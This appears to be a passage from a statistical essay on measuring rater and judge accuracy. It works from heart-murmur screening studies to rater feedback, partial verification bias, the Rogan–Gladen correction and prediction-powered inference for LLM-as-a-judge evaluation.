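*Development and validation of AI-Enhanced auscultation for valvular heart disease screening* (McDonald, Gales and colleagues, 2026) compared general practitioners with an algorithm trained on echo results. The test used recordings from 263 patients who had all had an echo. Fourteen British general practitioners, with between 0 and 28 years of experience, listened through headphones and said whether each patient had significant valve disease. The only thing they knew about the patients was their sex. The researchers divided the patients into 12 sets, so most patients had a verdict from only one doctor. Where several doctors had judged the same patient, the researchers used the majority verdict and counted a tie as disease.

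| | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General practitioners, combined | 62% | 64% | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Algorithm | 72% | 82% | 1.50 | 0.92 |

The algorithm's stricter threshold doesn't explain its lead. If the doctors had raised their threshold to 0.92, they would have matched its specificity of 82%, but their sensitivity would have dropped to 40%. The researchers picked the algorithm's cut-off after the fact, which may slightly inflate its sensitivity and specificity, but d′ should depend much less on that choice. The bell curves are only approximate. A d′ of 1.50 implies an area under the curve of about 0.86, but the measured area was 0.83.

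The doctors might have done better with a patient in front of them, as McDonald and colleagues acknowledge. Pooling their verdicts also lowers their d′, because they had very different thresholds. For example, if two doctors each have a d′ of 1, but one has a threshold of 0 and the other a threshold of 1, their pooled verdicts have a d′ of only 0.88. Adopting the same threshold could therefore remove some of the doctors' shortfall without any of them hearing better. It wouldn't remove all of it, because even when the doctors were scored individually, 13 of the 14 had a lower Youden's J than the algorithm had on the same patients, and the other one equalled it.

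Two doctors heard the same 26 patients and agreed on 17. In all nine disagreements, the same doctor reported disease. If they had used the same threshold, each disagreement would have been equally likely to go either way, and all nine would have gone in one direction only about once in 256 times. The doctors seem to have ranked the patients in much the same order but used different thresholds, so moving either doctor's threshold could have produced agreement on all 26.

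Which doctor should adjust their grading depends on the nine patients' echocardiogram results and on how much worse it is to miss a diseased valve than to order an unnecessary scan.

Other disagreements would remain even if all the doctors used the same threshold. All 14 doctors listened to six patients in common. They broadly agreed about three, two of whom had severe aortic stenosis, and disagreed about the other three, including one with severe aortic regurgitation. If that patient's leak sounded no worse than a healthy heart, a threshold low enough to catch it would also flag many healthy people.

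The doctors answered only yes or no, so nobody can check how well their confidence matched their accuracy. The algorithm gave probabilities, and its expected calibration error was 0.08, which means they were off by about 8 percentage points on average. To calculate this figure, researchers sort the cases into bands by stated probability, measure the gap in each band between the average probability and the share of patients who had the disease, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of cases.

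### Practice for the ear

To improve students' ability to tell murmurs apart, one American medical school had 41 second-year students listen to four basic murmurs 500 times each, some under supervision and some alone. Their recognition scores rose from 14% to 85% with supervision and from 21% to 86% without it. Scores for ten students who did no listening rose from 24% to 32%. Repetition taught the students to name the four murmurs, with or without a supervisor. Doctors must also judge whether a murmur is innocent, though.

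Skill with recorded or simulated sounds may not carry over fully to patients. At another American school, 77 third-year students practised with a computer tutorial and a patient simulator until they reached a pass mark. They later identified 93.8% of simulated heart sounds correctly, against 73.9% for 31 fourth-year students who had not taken the course. With real patients, the gap shrank from 20 percentage points to 7 (81.8% against 75.1%). In Oslo, Sverdrup, Jensen and colleagues (*Training auscultatory skills*, 2010) randomly assigned groups of third-year students to four extra hours of training, either with simulated sounds or at the bedside. Each student then examined four real patients and described the findings in writing. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly. Both had extra training, so the comparison can't show whether either kind helped.

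Teachers can also use the scan in lessons. Galusko, Bodger and colleagues (2018), in *Hand-held ultrasonography*, taught students about murmurs with portable ultrasound devices, and the share of murmurs the students recognised by ear alone rose from 23% to 93%. The evidence is weaker than the size of this rise suggests. The sessions had 40, 8 and 6 students, and the p-value for the rise was 0.017. A 70-point rise among 40 students would normally give a far smaller p-value, so the result probably comes from one of the two smaller groups. The study also compared students with their own earlier scores, which might have risen after any lesson on murmurs.

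### Feedback after every answer

A study of people judging AI-written text gives better evidence on feedback itself. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed pairs of passages, each about 100 words long, to 254 native Czech speakers. Both passages in a pair continued the same original text, but a person had written one and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had written the other. For each of 17 pairs, participants chose the passage they thought a person had written and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either the right answer after every pair or only a total score at the end.

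The people who saw the answers were right 65.1% of the time, and the others 55.4%. Since the task was to choose between two passages, this is a gain in discrimination. Accuracy in such a task equals Φ(d′/√2), so d′ was about 0.55 with feedback and 0.19 without. Those who saw the answers also kept improving. Each further pair multiplied their odds of being right by about 1.05, which over ten pairs would raise someone's accuracy from 55% to 67%. The other group showed no significant trend.

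People who got feedback learned, among other things, to distrust a misleading cue. The researchers had also asked which passage was easier to read. Without feedback, the odds of a right answer were 7.9 times as high when the participant found the human passage easier, compared with 3.4 times with feedback. People without feedback were evidently treating readability as a sign of human authorship, and were wrong when the model's passage was more readable. A few of them were wrong in most pairs, probably because they followed a mistaken rule to the end. Nobody in the feedback group was wrong that often.

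Feedback also changed how confidence related to accuracy. Both groups were about equally confident on average (4.2 and 4.3). Without feedback, people were less accurate the more confident they felt, and they were right less than half the time when they gave the highest confidence rating. That pattern disappeared with feedback. Milička and colleagues say that the feedback group's confidence came to track its accuracy. The group's most confident answers appeared to fit that claim, but the link between confidence and accuracy in that group was not significant in their statistical model.

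The researchers knew who had written every passage, so the feedback was always right. Few grading tasks have feedback that reliable. Judging whether a model wrote a passage is also easier than judging whether the passage is good.

### Learning from colleagues

Without an answer key, raters usually get feedback from each other. Mei and colleagues trained their raters this way for the review of 284 papers. Three junior colleagues and two lead researchers coded the same ten papers, noting for example whether a paper reported how much it paid its raters. The juniors then met the leads one at a time to go over the differences, and everyone coded five more papers. On those five, the juniors matched the leads' agreed answers on 81% of the yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51.

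This training works well when the leads are right, and it can improve the task as well as the raters. For example, Mei and colleagues rewrote several unclear definitions after these meetings. But a junior who learns to match a lead will also learn the lead's mistakes.

Suppose the scans showed valve disease in two of the nine patients the two doctors disagreed about. The stricter doctor, who cleared all nine, was then right about seven of them, and the other doctor was right about two. Now suppose they meet without the scans, and the stricter doctor defers to the other, who is more senior. They will agree on all 26 patients instead of 17, but the stricter doctor will be wrong about five more patients. Anyone measuring only agreement would call the meeting a success. If both doctors saw the scans instead, the senior doctor would have seven judgments to correct and the stricter doctor would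 have two.

An answer key shows that a rater's verdict was wrong, but not why. A colleague may be able to explain what the rater overlooked, so an evaluator can show raters the confirmed answer first and let them discuss the reasons afterwards.

### The mix of test questions

Companies that hire raters online often mix in questions with known answers. Raters see whether they answered correctly, and the company removes those who are wrong too often. Raters learn from the content of these questions, but they also notice which answer is usually correct.

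In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (2010), Le, Edmonds and colleagues paid workers to judge whether products in an online shop's search results matched the customer's query. Workers first had to complete 20 training items, then saw five more items with known answers for every 20 ordinary ones, with an explanation after each mistake. "Not matching" was the correct label for 83% of the ordinary items. The researchers ran five versions of the job, varying how often "not matching" was correct in the training items.

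| "Not matching" in the training items | Workers' average accuracy | Share of "not matching" items that workers labelled as such |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 69% | 70% |
| 23% | 71% | 71% |
| 47% | 75% | 77% |
| 56% | 76% | 80% |
| 84% | 79% | 83% |

The more often "not matching" was right in training, the more readily workers used it afterwards. Their accuracy rose as well, but that is weak evidence of skill, since a worker who answered "not matching" every time would have scored 83% and beaten all five groups.

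Majority votes were most accurate, at 87.7%, after training in which 47% of the items were labeled "not matching", compared with 85% after training on a mix that resembled the real items. Le and colleagues recommend balanced training items on this basis. However, the percentages suggest a test set of about 300 items, which would mean the two results differed by only eight items. Each version of the job also had only 17 to 37 workers who passed the training. The steady change in how workers used the label is stronger evidence than the ranking of the mixes.

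*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) found the same drift in a larger experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The users looked for blasts, a cancerous type of white blood cell. Two-thirds of the images were ordinary work without feedback, and 20% of those showed blasts. The remaining third had known answers, which users saw after each response. Blasts appeared in 20% of the known-answer images for some users and 50% for others.

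With the 20% mix, users missed 35–40% of the blasts in the ordinary images and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the other cells. With the 50% mix, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer together. The ordinary images were the same for everyone, so the feedback had moved the users' thresholds.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a missed blast is compared with a false alarm. Among 1,000 images with 200 blasts, lowering the miss rate by one percentage point catches two more blasts, while raising the false alarm rate by one point adds eight false alarms. If each point off the miss rate adds a point to the false alarm rate, balanced feedback is better only when a missed blast is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be true for cancer, but it probably isn't for a slightly clumsy sentence in a chatbot's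 answer.

### Correcting the confidence afterwards

An evaluator can also leave the raters alone and adjust their answers. About half of the DiagnosUs users gave a probability that the cell was a blast instead of a yes or no. Epping and colleagues used the known-answer images to fit a correction for each user:

ln[*q* / (1 − *q*)] = α × ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] + β

Here *p* is the probability the user gave and *q* is the corrected one. β moves all the probabilities up or down, and α spreads them out or pulls them together. For example, with an α of 1 and a β of 1.7, a stated 36% becomes 75%. If α is positive, the correction keeps each user's images in the same order, so it can't improve that user's discrimination.

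In the group with the 20% mix, correcting each user separately made the misses worse. Users missed about 60% of blasts and raised false alarms on about 3% of other cells. Their d′ hardly changed (roughly 1.5 before and 1.6 after), but their threshold became much stricter. This is likely because, when only one cell in five is a blast, an unsure person's honest estimate is usually below 50% even for a blast, and the researchers counted anything below 50% as "not a blast". Calibrating confidence does not ensure a sensible threshold, and a lower cut-off would have worked better here.

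Averaging nine users' corrected probabilities didn't solve the problem by itself. In one example, images with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts about three-quarters of the time. Epping and colleagues then applied the same formula again, this time to the averages. The group's misses fell from about 55% to 9%, with false alarms still around 3%. Together, the nine users could already tell the cells apart quite well, but the 50% cut-off was in the wrong place for their averages.

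Without such a correction, adding more raters can make the combined judgment worse. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of images, students knew that only 10% of the cells were blasts, and missed 51% of the blasts on average. A majority vote of seven students missed even more. By the same arithmetic, if three raters each miss 60% of faults independently, their majority vote misses 65%.

Models trained on the labels picked up much of the raters' bias. With the 20% mix, the combined yes-or-no labels missed 28% of blasts, and image-recognition networks trained on those labels missed 24%. A reward model trained on grades from people who rarely report a fault could plausibly miss faults in the same way, though these raters were labelling cells rather than grading AI outputs.

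### How little a short test proves

*Prompting in the Dark* (2025) points out that cost and privacy often make known answers unavailable. Tests for raters therefore tend to be short. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), people who judged AI-written feedback on stories first read a tutorial and then took a quiz on three stories that experts had already marked. Afterwards, the researchers checked how long raters took and how well they agreed with each other, looked more closely at unusual ones, and had other people redo about 360 responses. A rater who worked at a normal pace and made the same mistake as the others could have passed all of these later checks.

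A short test can also select raters instead of teaching them. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) describes a qualifying test for people who mark errors in machine-written text. Of the 230 people who took it, 50 were invited to continue. The test appears to have used only five texts, so some of the 50 probably qualified by luck, and a few good raters probably failed to qualify.

Ding (2026), in *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, openly acknowledges how little a trial of this size can show. The study compares five commercial systems with 26 human interpreters at turning spoken English into Chinese. Ding and a second expert, each with more than 15 years of experience, first aligned their standards on sample performances and then scored five human performances separately. Ding measured their agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that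 comes from the performances rather than the raters.

| What the raters scored | Intraclass correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of meaning | 0.970 | 0.741–0.997 |
| Quality of the Chinese | 0.926 | 0.270–0.992 |

The two correlations look excellent, but as Ding says, the interval for the second runs from poor to near-perfect agreement. The raters scored everything else together and settled their differences by discussion, so there are no later separate scores to narrow that range. The trial also included only five human performances and no machine output. The scale later needed an extra bottom grade for largely unintelligible machine translations, and the trial could hardly have shown whether the two raters would use that grade in the same way. There was also no outside check on their scores.

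A test with known answers can also be too small. A rater who gets five out of five right could, by the usual 95% standard, have a true accuracy as low as 48%. For a rater who gets thirty out of thirty, the lower limit is 88%. Only the faulty cases measure sensitivity. If a fifth of the cases are faulty, a test of 30 contains six faults, and a rater who catches all six could still be missing nearly half of the faults in ordinary work.

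If half of the test cases are faulty, an evaluator needs only 60 cases to get 30 faults, instead of 150. But if raters see the answers, that mix will make them more willing to report faults, as it did with the cell images. An evaluator can avoid this by using separate cases for teaching and for measuring. The teaching cases come with answers, and the evaluator chooses the share of faulty ones to set the raters' threshold for reporting a fault. The measuring cases come without answers and are spread thinly through the ordinary work, so they barely change how often raters see a fault.

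## Checking only some cases, and correcting for it

The Tromsø researchers scanned people whether or not the listeners had heard a murmur. Ordinary clinics can't afford to scan everyone. They scan many patients with a murmur and few of the others, so they have a listener's judgment for every patient but a scan result for only some. Researchers call this partial verification. It happens in AI evaluation whenever a senior reviewer rechecks only the outputs that a rater failed. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) write in *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* that people typically check AI outputs selectively, confirming some good outputs and leaving most of the rest unlabelled.

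### Scanning a tenth of the people without a murmur

Suppose a clinic had examined the 2,082 Tromsø participants, then scanned all 487 people with a murmur but only 160 of the 1,595 without one, chosen at random. At the rate the survey found, about 25 of those 160 would have significant valve disease.

| | Disease on the scan | No disease on the scan | Total scanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murmur heard (all scanned) | 139 | 348 | 487 |
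| No murmur heard (a tenth scanned) | 25 | 135 | 160 |
| Total | 164 | 483 | 647 |

Sensitivity now appears to be 139 of 164, or 85%, instead of the true 35.5%, and specificity appears to be 135 of 483, or 28%, instead of the true 79.4%. The listeners haven't changed. The clinic is no longer counting nine-tenths of the cases they missed, which raises their apparent sensitivity, or nine-tenths of the healthy people they cleared, which lowers their apparent specificity.

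The predictive values are still correct. Of the people with a murmur, 28.5% have disease, the same as before, and of the people without one, about 84% are healthy. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that predictive values stay unbiased as long as the verdict alone determines who gets checked.

A clinic that scanned nobody without a murmur couldn't estimate sensitivity. It could have missed anywhere from 0 to 1,595 cases, so sensitivity could be anywhere from 8% to 100%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) calls limits like these "identification bounds" because they follow from the checked cases without any assumption about the unchecked ones. Checking more of the flagged cases doesn't narrow these bounds.

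### Weighting the missing people back in

Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. The clinic scanned 160 of the 1,595 people without a murmur, so each one scanned represents about ten people. Multiplying by 1,595/160 turns the 25 missed cases into 249 and the 135 correctly cleared people into 1,346. Sensitivity becomes 139 / (139 + 249), or 36%, and specificity becomes 1,346 / (1,346 + 348), or 79%. Both are within half a percentage point of the true values.

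The same correction can be written with predictive values. If a rater flags *F* cases and clears *C*, then

sensitivity = *F* × PPV / [*F* × PPV + *C* × (1 − NPV)]

where PPV and NPV are the positive and negative predictive values among the checked cases.

The correction depends on the small number of missed cases that the check happens to find. If a random sample of 160 people contains 25 with the disease, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 22%, which puts the corrected sensitivity anywhere from 28% to 45%. The uncertainty is much greater when missed cases are rare. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example in which 500 people have a cancer scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of the 100 people with an abnormal scan and find 50 cancers. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 people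 with a normal scan.

| Cancers found in the 40 people with a normal scan | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

One patient can therefore move the result by 10 points or more. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in published work. A study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but it had found no missed cases, and one would have lowered the figure to about 70%. In their simulations of a screening programme where a tenth of the 5,000 participants had the definitive test, the corrected estimates were about as imprecise as those from a study of 100 people who all had it.

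The correction also assumes that, among people with the same verdict, the choice of whom to check is unrelated to who is ill. Suppose the clinic's doctors had scanned 160 people without a murmur because those people were short of breath, and 30% had valve disease. Weighting would then turn 48 cases into about 479 and give a sensitivity of 22%, well below the truth. If the clinic has recorded the reason for each scan, it can weight breathless people and everyone else separately, an extension described in *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, but it can't correct for a doctor's unrecorded hunch. Newer techniques, such as the resampling methods in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025), address the same bias under the same kind of assumption. Choosing the cleared cases at random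 makes the assumption true by design, and costs no more than choosing them any other way.

### Studies in which everyone has a murmur

Medical guidelines have to rely on studies that checked only some cases. NICE's *Evidence review for symptoms and signs indicating need for echocardiography*, the basis for the English referral advice, covers 30 studies of murmurs as a sign of valve disease. Some of them enrolled only people with a murmur, so they can show what share of people with a murmur have valve disease but not how many people with valve disease have no murmur.

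This gap mattered because the committee cared most about sensitivity. It wanted to avoid sending people with valve disease home without a scan, and it looked for signs with a sensitivity of at least 60%. NICE kept the murmur-only studies but downgraded them as indirect evidence. They still helped it judge how many scans would find no valve disease. In five of the six, fewer than 60% of the people with a murmur had valve disease. That and the strain on echo services were reasons not to recommend a scan for everyone with a murmur.

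A British clinic tried adding a cheaper check between the stethoscope and the standard echocardiogram. *Murmur clinic* (2019) reports on 175 people without symptoms whose general practitioners had heard a murmur. A cardiologist saw the first 75 patients and a scientist saw the next 100, listening to each patient's heart and doing a quick bedside scan. Every patient also had a standard echo.

The standard echo showed an abnormality in 52 patients, or 30%. The quick scan identified all 52 and raised no false alarms. Listening alone also raised no false alarms, but its sensitivity was 91% for the cardiologist and 83% for the scientist. If the quick scan is as accurate as these results suggest, the clinic could spare the other 123 patients a standard echo. But the sample included only 52 abnormal hearts, so the scan's true sensitivity could be as low as 93%.

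The sensitivities of 91% and 83% are compatible with the 35.5% in Tromsø because everyone at the clinic was there after a general practitioner had heard something, so people with silent leaks never arrived. A second reviewer who rechecks only the AI outputs that a first rater flagged will look better than they are for the same reason, and the two stages together will miss any fault that the first rater passed.

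### From flagged cases to true prevalence

Sometimes nobody needs to know which cases are faulty, only how many. The share that a rater flags is a poor estimate, because it leaves out the faults the rater missed and includes the false alarms. Rogan and Gladen, in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), showed how to adjust it. Let π be the true prevalence, *p* the share flagged, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. The flagged cases are the true cases that the rater caught plus the false alarms:

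*p* = *Se* × π + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

π = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J. In Tromsø the listeners flagged 23.4% of people, so the estimate is (0.234 + 0.794 − 1) / (0.355 + 0.794 − 1), which comes to 18.8% before rounding. This equals the share with disease on the scan, as it must, because the error rates came from the same people. The formula is useful when listeners examine people who haven't been scanned, and the estimate's accuracy then depends on how well the listeners' error rates are known.

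| Specificity used in the formula | Estimate for the Tromsø listeners | Estimate for a rater with 90% sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Two points too low | 6% | 17% |
| Correct | 19% | 19% |
| Two points too high | 28% | 21% |

The numerator for the Tromsø listeners is only 0.028, so an error of 0.02 in specificity nearly eliminates or nearly doubles it. An error that size is plausible even in a large study. Davidsen and colleagues scanned 1,690 people without significant disease, and their 95% interval for specificity still runs from 77.4% to 81.3%. Someone who used their error rates to estimate the prevalence of valve disease in another town could listen to every resident and still not know whether it was nearer 6% or 28%.

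The estimator fails in similar ways on AI outputs. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which an automated judge flagged nothing and human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When nothing is flagged, the formula can only return zero or a negative number. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one catalogue of films rested on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, mentioned earlier, had a much better basis for its correction. Its classifier, which decided whether two review comments were similar, had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%.

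False alarms matter most when faults are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a model to estimate daily what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. If the true share is 0.1% and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content, about half of what it flags is acceptable, and the estimate is about twice the true share. Missing a tenth of the violations would lower the estimate by only a tenth. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure, but its rule of thumb is to apply the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

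### Correcting automated judges

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) brought the estimator to general language model evaluation in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, first posted in November 2025. In their setup, a judge marks answers as correct or incorrect, and humans label a small sample. In their main example, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. If a model is right half the time, the judge accepts 60% of its answers. If it is right 90% of the time, the judge accepts 84%. The raw score is too high for the weak model and too low for the strong one, so a true gap of 40 points shrinks to 24.

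Lee and colleagues apply the Rogan–Gladen formula and add a confidence interval. Its width depends on three sources of error:

variance ≈ [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / J²

Here θ is the model's true accuracy, *p* is the share of *n* answers that the judge accepts, and *q*₁ and *q*₀ are the shares of correct and incorrect answers that it judges correctly, measured on *m*₁ and *m*₀ checked answers. Judge verdicts are easy to collect, so *n* can be large enough to make the first term very small. The other two terms shrink only with more human labels, and dividing by J² magnifies all three terms when the judge is weak.

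In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 checked ones, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except at a few values of θ where the judge's errors canceled out. Lee and colleagues also used GPT-4.1-mini to judge pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models answered better. Correction brought the average bias for six older models close to zero, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

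An evaluator could instead ignore the judge and count the human labels. For the judge above and a model that is right half the time, counting 200 human labels directly gives an interval about 14 points wide, while using them to correct the judge gives one about 18 points wide, even with unlimited judge verdicts. Under the condition Lee and colleagues derive, a judge that is equally good on correct and incorrect answers must be right at least 85% of the time for correction to give a narrower interval for this model, and 93% of the time for a model that is right on 90% of questions. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

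### Prediction-powered inference

A different method makes better use of the same labels. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's average score and subtracts the judge's average error on the checked sample. Suppose the judge accepts 60% of 10,000 unchecked answers. On 200 checked answers it accepts 58%, while people accept 48%. The judge is 10 points too generous, so the estimate is 50%. A tuned version, PPI++, decides how much weight the judge deserves:

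estimate = human average on checked answers + λ × (judge's average on unchecked answers − judge's average on checked answers)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. With λ at 0.6, the estimate in the example is 49.2%.

In January 2026, Chen, Lu and colleagues compared these methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They proved that in large samples the original method is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that no standard method is more precise than the tuned version when verdicts are yes or no. They also simulated 2,000 answers with 1% to 10% of them checked. When the judge was right 60% of the time, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

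Chen and colleagues also describe a third estimator that is just as precise as PPI++ for yes-or-no verdicts. It finds how often each verdict is right in the checked sample, then applies those rates to all the verdicts. The calculation is the same as for the murmur clinic that scanned a tenth of its cleared patients. In Tromsø, 28.5% of the people with a murmur and 15.9% of those without one had disease, which gives an overall disease rate of 0.234 × 28.5% + 0.766 × 15.9% = 18.8%. These predictive values are much easier to measure precisely than a ratio of two small differences, so the estimate no longer ranges from 6% to 28%.

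Chen and colleagues used real votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. They checked a random 10% of between 414 and 494 comparisons.

| Method | Average width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 76–96 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 35–44 points |
| PPI++ and equally efficient methods | 27–30 points |

An interval 96 points wide leaves the win rate almost unknown. Even the best methods gained little from the judges here. Counting the 41 to 49 human labels alone would give an interval about 25 points wide. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, had a J of only 0.14 to 0.46 on these comparisons.

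How much a judge can help depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth:

ρ² = J² × π(1 − π) / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

With unlimited judge verdicts and an efficient method, an evaluator can reduce the number of checks needed for the same precision by a fraction ρ². If a fifth of outputs are faulty and a judge has 90% sensitivity and specificity, ρ² is 0.53, so the judge saves about half the checks. For the Tromsø listeners, ρ² (the same expression that gave the expected kappa earlier) is 0.02, so knowing who had a murmur would save a researcher only 2% of the scans needed to estimate how common valve disease is.

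Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen does have one advantage: it remains unbiased when the share of correct answers differs between the checked sample and the rest, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both. Fiedler (2026) warns in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that those rates can differ between tested models by enough to reverse a comparison of them.

### Limiting how bad the judge can look

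Estimates of a judge's error rates can be far off when there are very few human labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, University College London and Google DeepMind, first posted April 2026) addresses this by adding limits to maximum likelihood estimation. Maximum likelihood finds the combination of failure rate, sensitivity and false alarm rate that makes the observed counts most probable. Without the limits, it is as precise as PPI++ in large samples. The limits keep the judge's sensitivity and false alarm rate each within a range calculated from the human labels. If the judge caught 8 of 10 confirmed failures, for example, its estimated sensitivity must lie between about 60% and 88%. Each range narrows as labels accumulate.

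The limits make the estimate steadier but can bias it if the judge's true rates lie outside them. Shen and colleagues analyse the simpler case in which the evaluator fixes both rates in advance. If the fixed values are slightly wrong, this method is still more accurate than the others when labels are few, because the gain in steadiness outweighs the bias. As labels are added, the other methods keep improving while the bias remains, so they become more accurate. When failures are rare, a wrong false alarm rate causes most of the error, as at Pinterest.

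They tested the method on toxic comments and on unsafe answers from a language model. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the alternatives. A version that also grouped cases by the judge's confidence, and estimated error rates separately for each group, reduced it by up to about 30% when labels were scarce. Since this error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 110 labels instead of 100, and a 30% reduction to having about 143. The mathematical analysis doesn't cover using the same labels both to set the limits and to compute the estimate, as the method does.

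### When people are the ones being corrected

All three papers correct a model's verdicts and treat human labels as the truth, an assumption that has problems. The algebra is the same if the verdicts come from people and the truth comes from a test suite or an expert panel, but three things change in practice.

Human verdicts cost money, so the evaluator can't treat *n* as unlimited. If raters grade *n* outputs and the evaluator checks *m* of them, the variance of an efficient estimate is about π(1 − π) × [(1 − ρ²)/*m* + ρ²/*n*]. Buying ratings is better than spending the whole budget on checks only if a check costs more than (1 + √(1 − ρ²))² / ρ² times as much as a rating. For a rater with 90% sensitivity and specificity, when a fifth of outputs are faulty, that threshold is about five. For the programmers tested by Kaufman and colleagues, when half the assertions are incorrect, it is about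 70. Running an assertion on test inputs costs almost nothing, so it isn't worth paying programmers to read assertions just to estimate how many are wrong. Ratings can be worth buying when each check means paying an expert to spend an hour on a long proof.

People also differ from each other and change over time. A model with fixed instructions has fairly stable error rates, but the two main Tromsø listeners became more practised as they worked, so error rates measured in the first month may not hold in the last. With 20 raters and 300 checks, each rater has only 15 checked outputs, far too few to estimate that person's error rates. The evaluator can still correct the group's total by assigning outputs to raters at random and spreading the checks over the whole period.

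Finally, correcting the total doesn't correct the individual verdicts. The Tromsø estimate of 18.8% doesn't show which people were the 253 whose disease the listeners missed. This is no problem for a developer who only wants a model's failure rate, but one who uses the grades as training data needs the individual verdicts to be right.

### Dividing a budget of 400 checks

Suppose raters have graded 10,000 programs, flagging 1,000 as faulty and clearing 9,000. Full checks are expensive, so the evaluator can check only 400 programs. Unknown to the evaluator, 600 of the flagged programs and 450 of the cleared ones are faulty. The raters' positive predictive value is therefore 60%, 5% of the programs they clear are faulty, and their sensitivity is 57%. The table shows the approximate 95% margins of error for these three rates under different checking plans.

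| Flagged and cleared programs checked | Missed faults found, on average | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity | Total number of faults (1,050) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 and 40 | 2 | ±4 points | ±33 points | ±610 |
| 200 and 200 | 10 | ±6 points | ±15 points | ±280 |
| 80 and 320 | 16 | ±10 points | ±12 points | ±230 |
| 40 and 360 (as in a plain random sample) | 18 | ±15 points | ±12 points | ±250 |

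Checking mostly flagged programs confirms many faults but leaves the raters' sensitivity almost unknown. The plan with 80 flagged and 320 cleared programs gives the best estimate of the total. It follows a rule named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, which gives each group checks in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its answers. With yes-or-no answers, the standard deviation is √[*r*(1 − *r*)], where *r* is the share of faulty programs. The products are 1,000 × 0.49 = 490 for the flagged group and 9,000 × 0.218, or about 1,960, for the cleared group, a ratio of one to four. If checks cost more in one group, the evaluator divides each group's figure by the square root of its cost per check.

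The evaluator doesn't know these shares beforehand, but a pilot of perhaps 30 checks in each group gives a rough idea, and the table suggests that the exact split matters little as long as the cleared group gets at least half the checks. Lee and colleagues also start with a small pilot, of about ten correct and ten incorrect answers. Their rule then divides the remaining checks between correct and incorrect answers. This is harder in practice than dividing them by the rater's verdict, which the evaluator already has, because nobody knows whether an answer is correct until someone has checked it.

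The best way to divide the scans also depends on what researchers want to estimate. In Tromsø, people with a murmur would get 27% of the scans under Neyman's rule if the goal were to estimate the prevalence of valve disease. They would get 41% under the best split for estimating the listeners' sensitivity. Researchers who wanted only the positive predictive value would scan only people with a murmur.

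An inexpensive second opinion can make the estimate from the same number of checks more precise. Suppose an automated judge flags 900 of the 9,000 cleared programs as doubtful, and 270 of those are faulty, compared with 180 of the other 8,100. Neyman's rule assigns 82 of the 320 checks to the flagged programs and 238 to the rest. Weighting each group's result by the group's size then gives an estimate of the missed faults as precise as one from about 480 checks without the judge. Programs can also be grouped by the raters' own confidence. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* points out that even miscalibrated confidence is useful if it separates outputs with different error rates.

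Pinterest goes further and gives each item its own chance of selection. That chance rises with the item's views and with a risk score from the site's safety models, and each sampled item is weighted by the inverse of its chance. A small constant added to the score gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection, so the estimate can include violations that the models scored as harmless.

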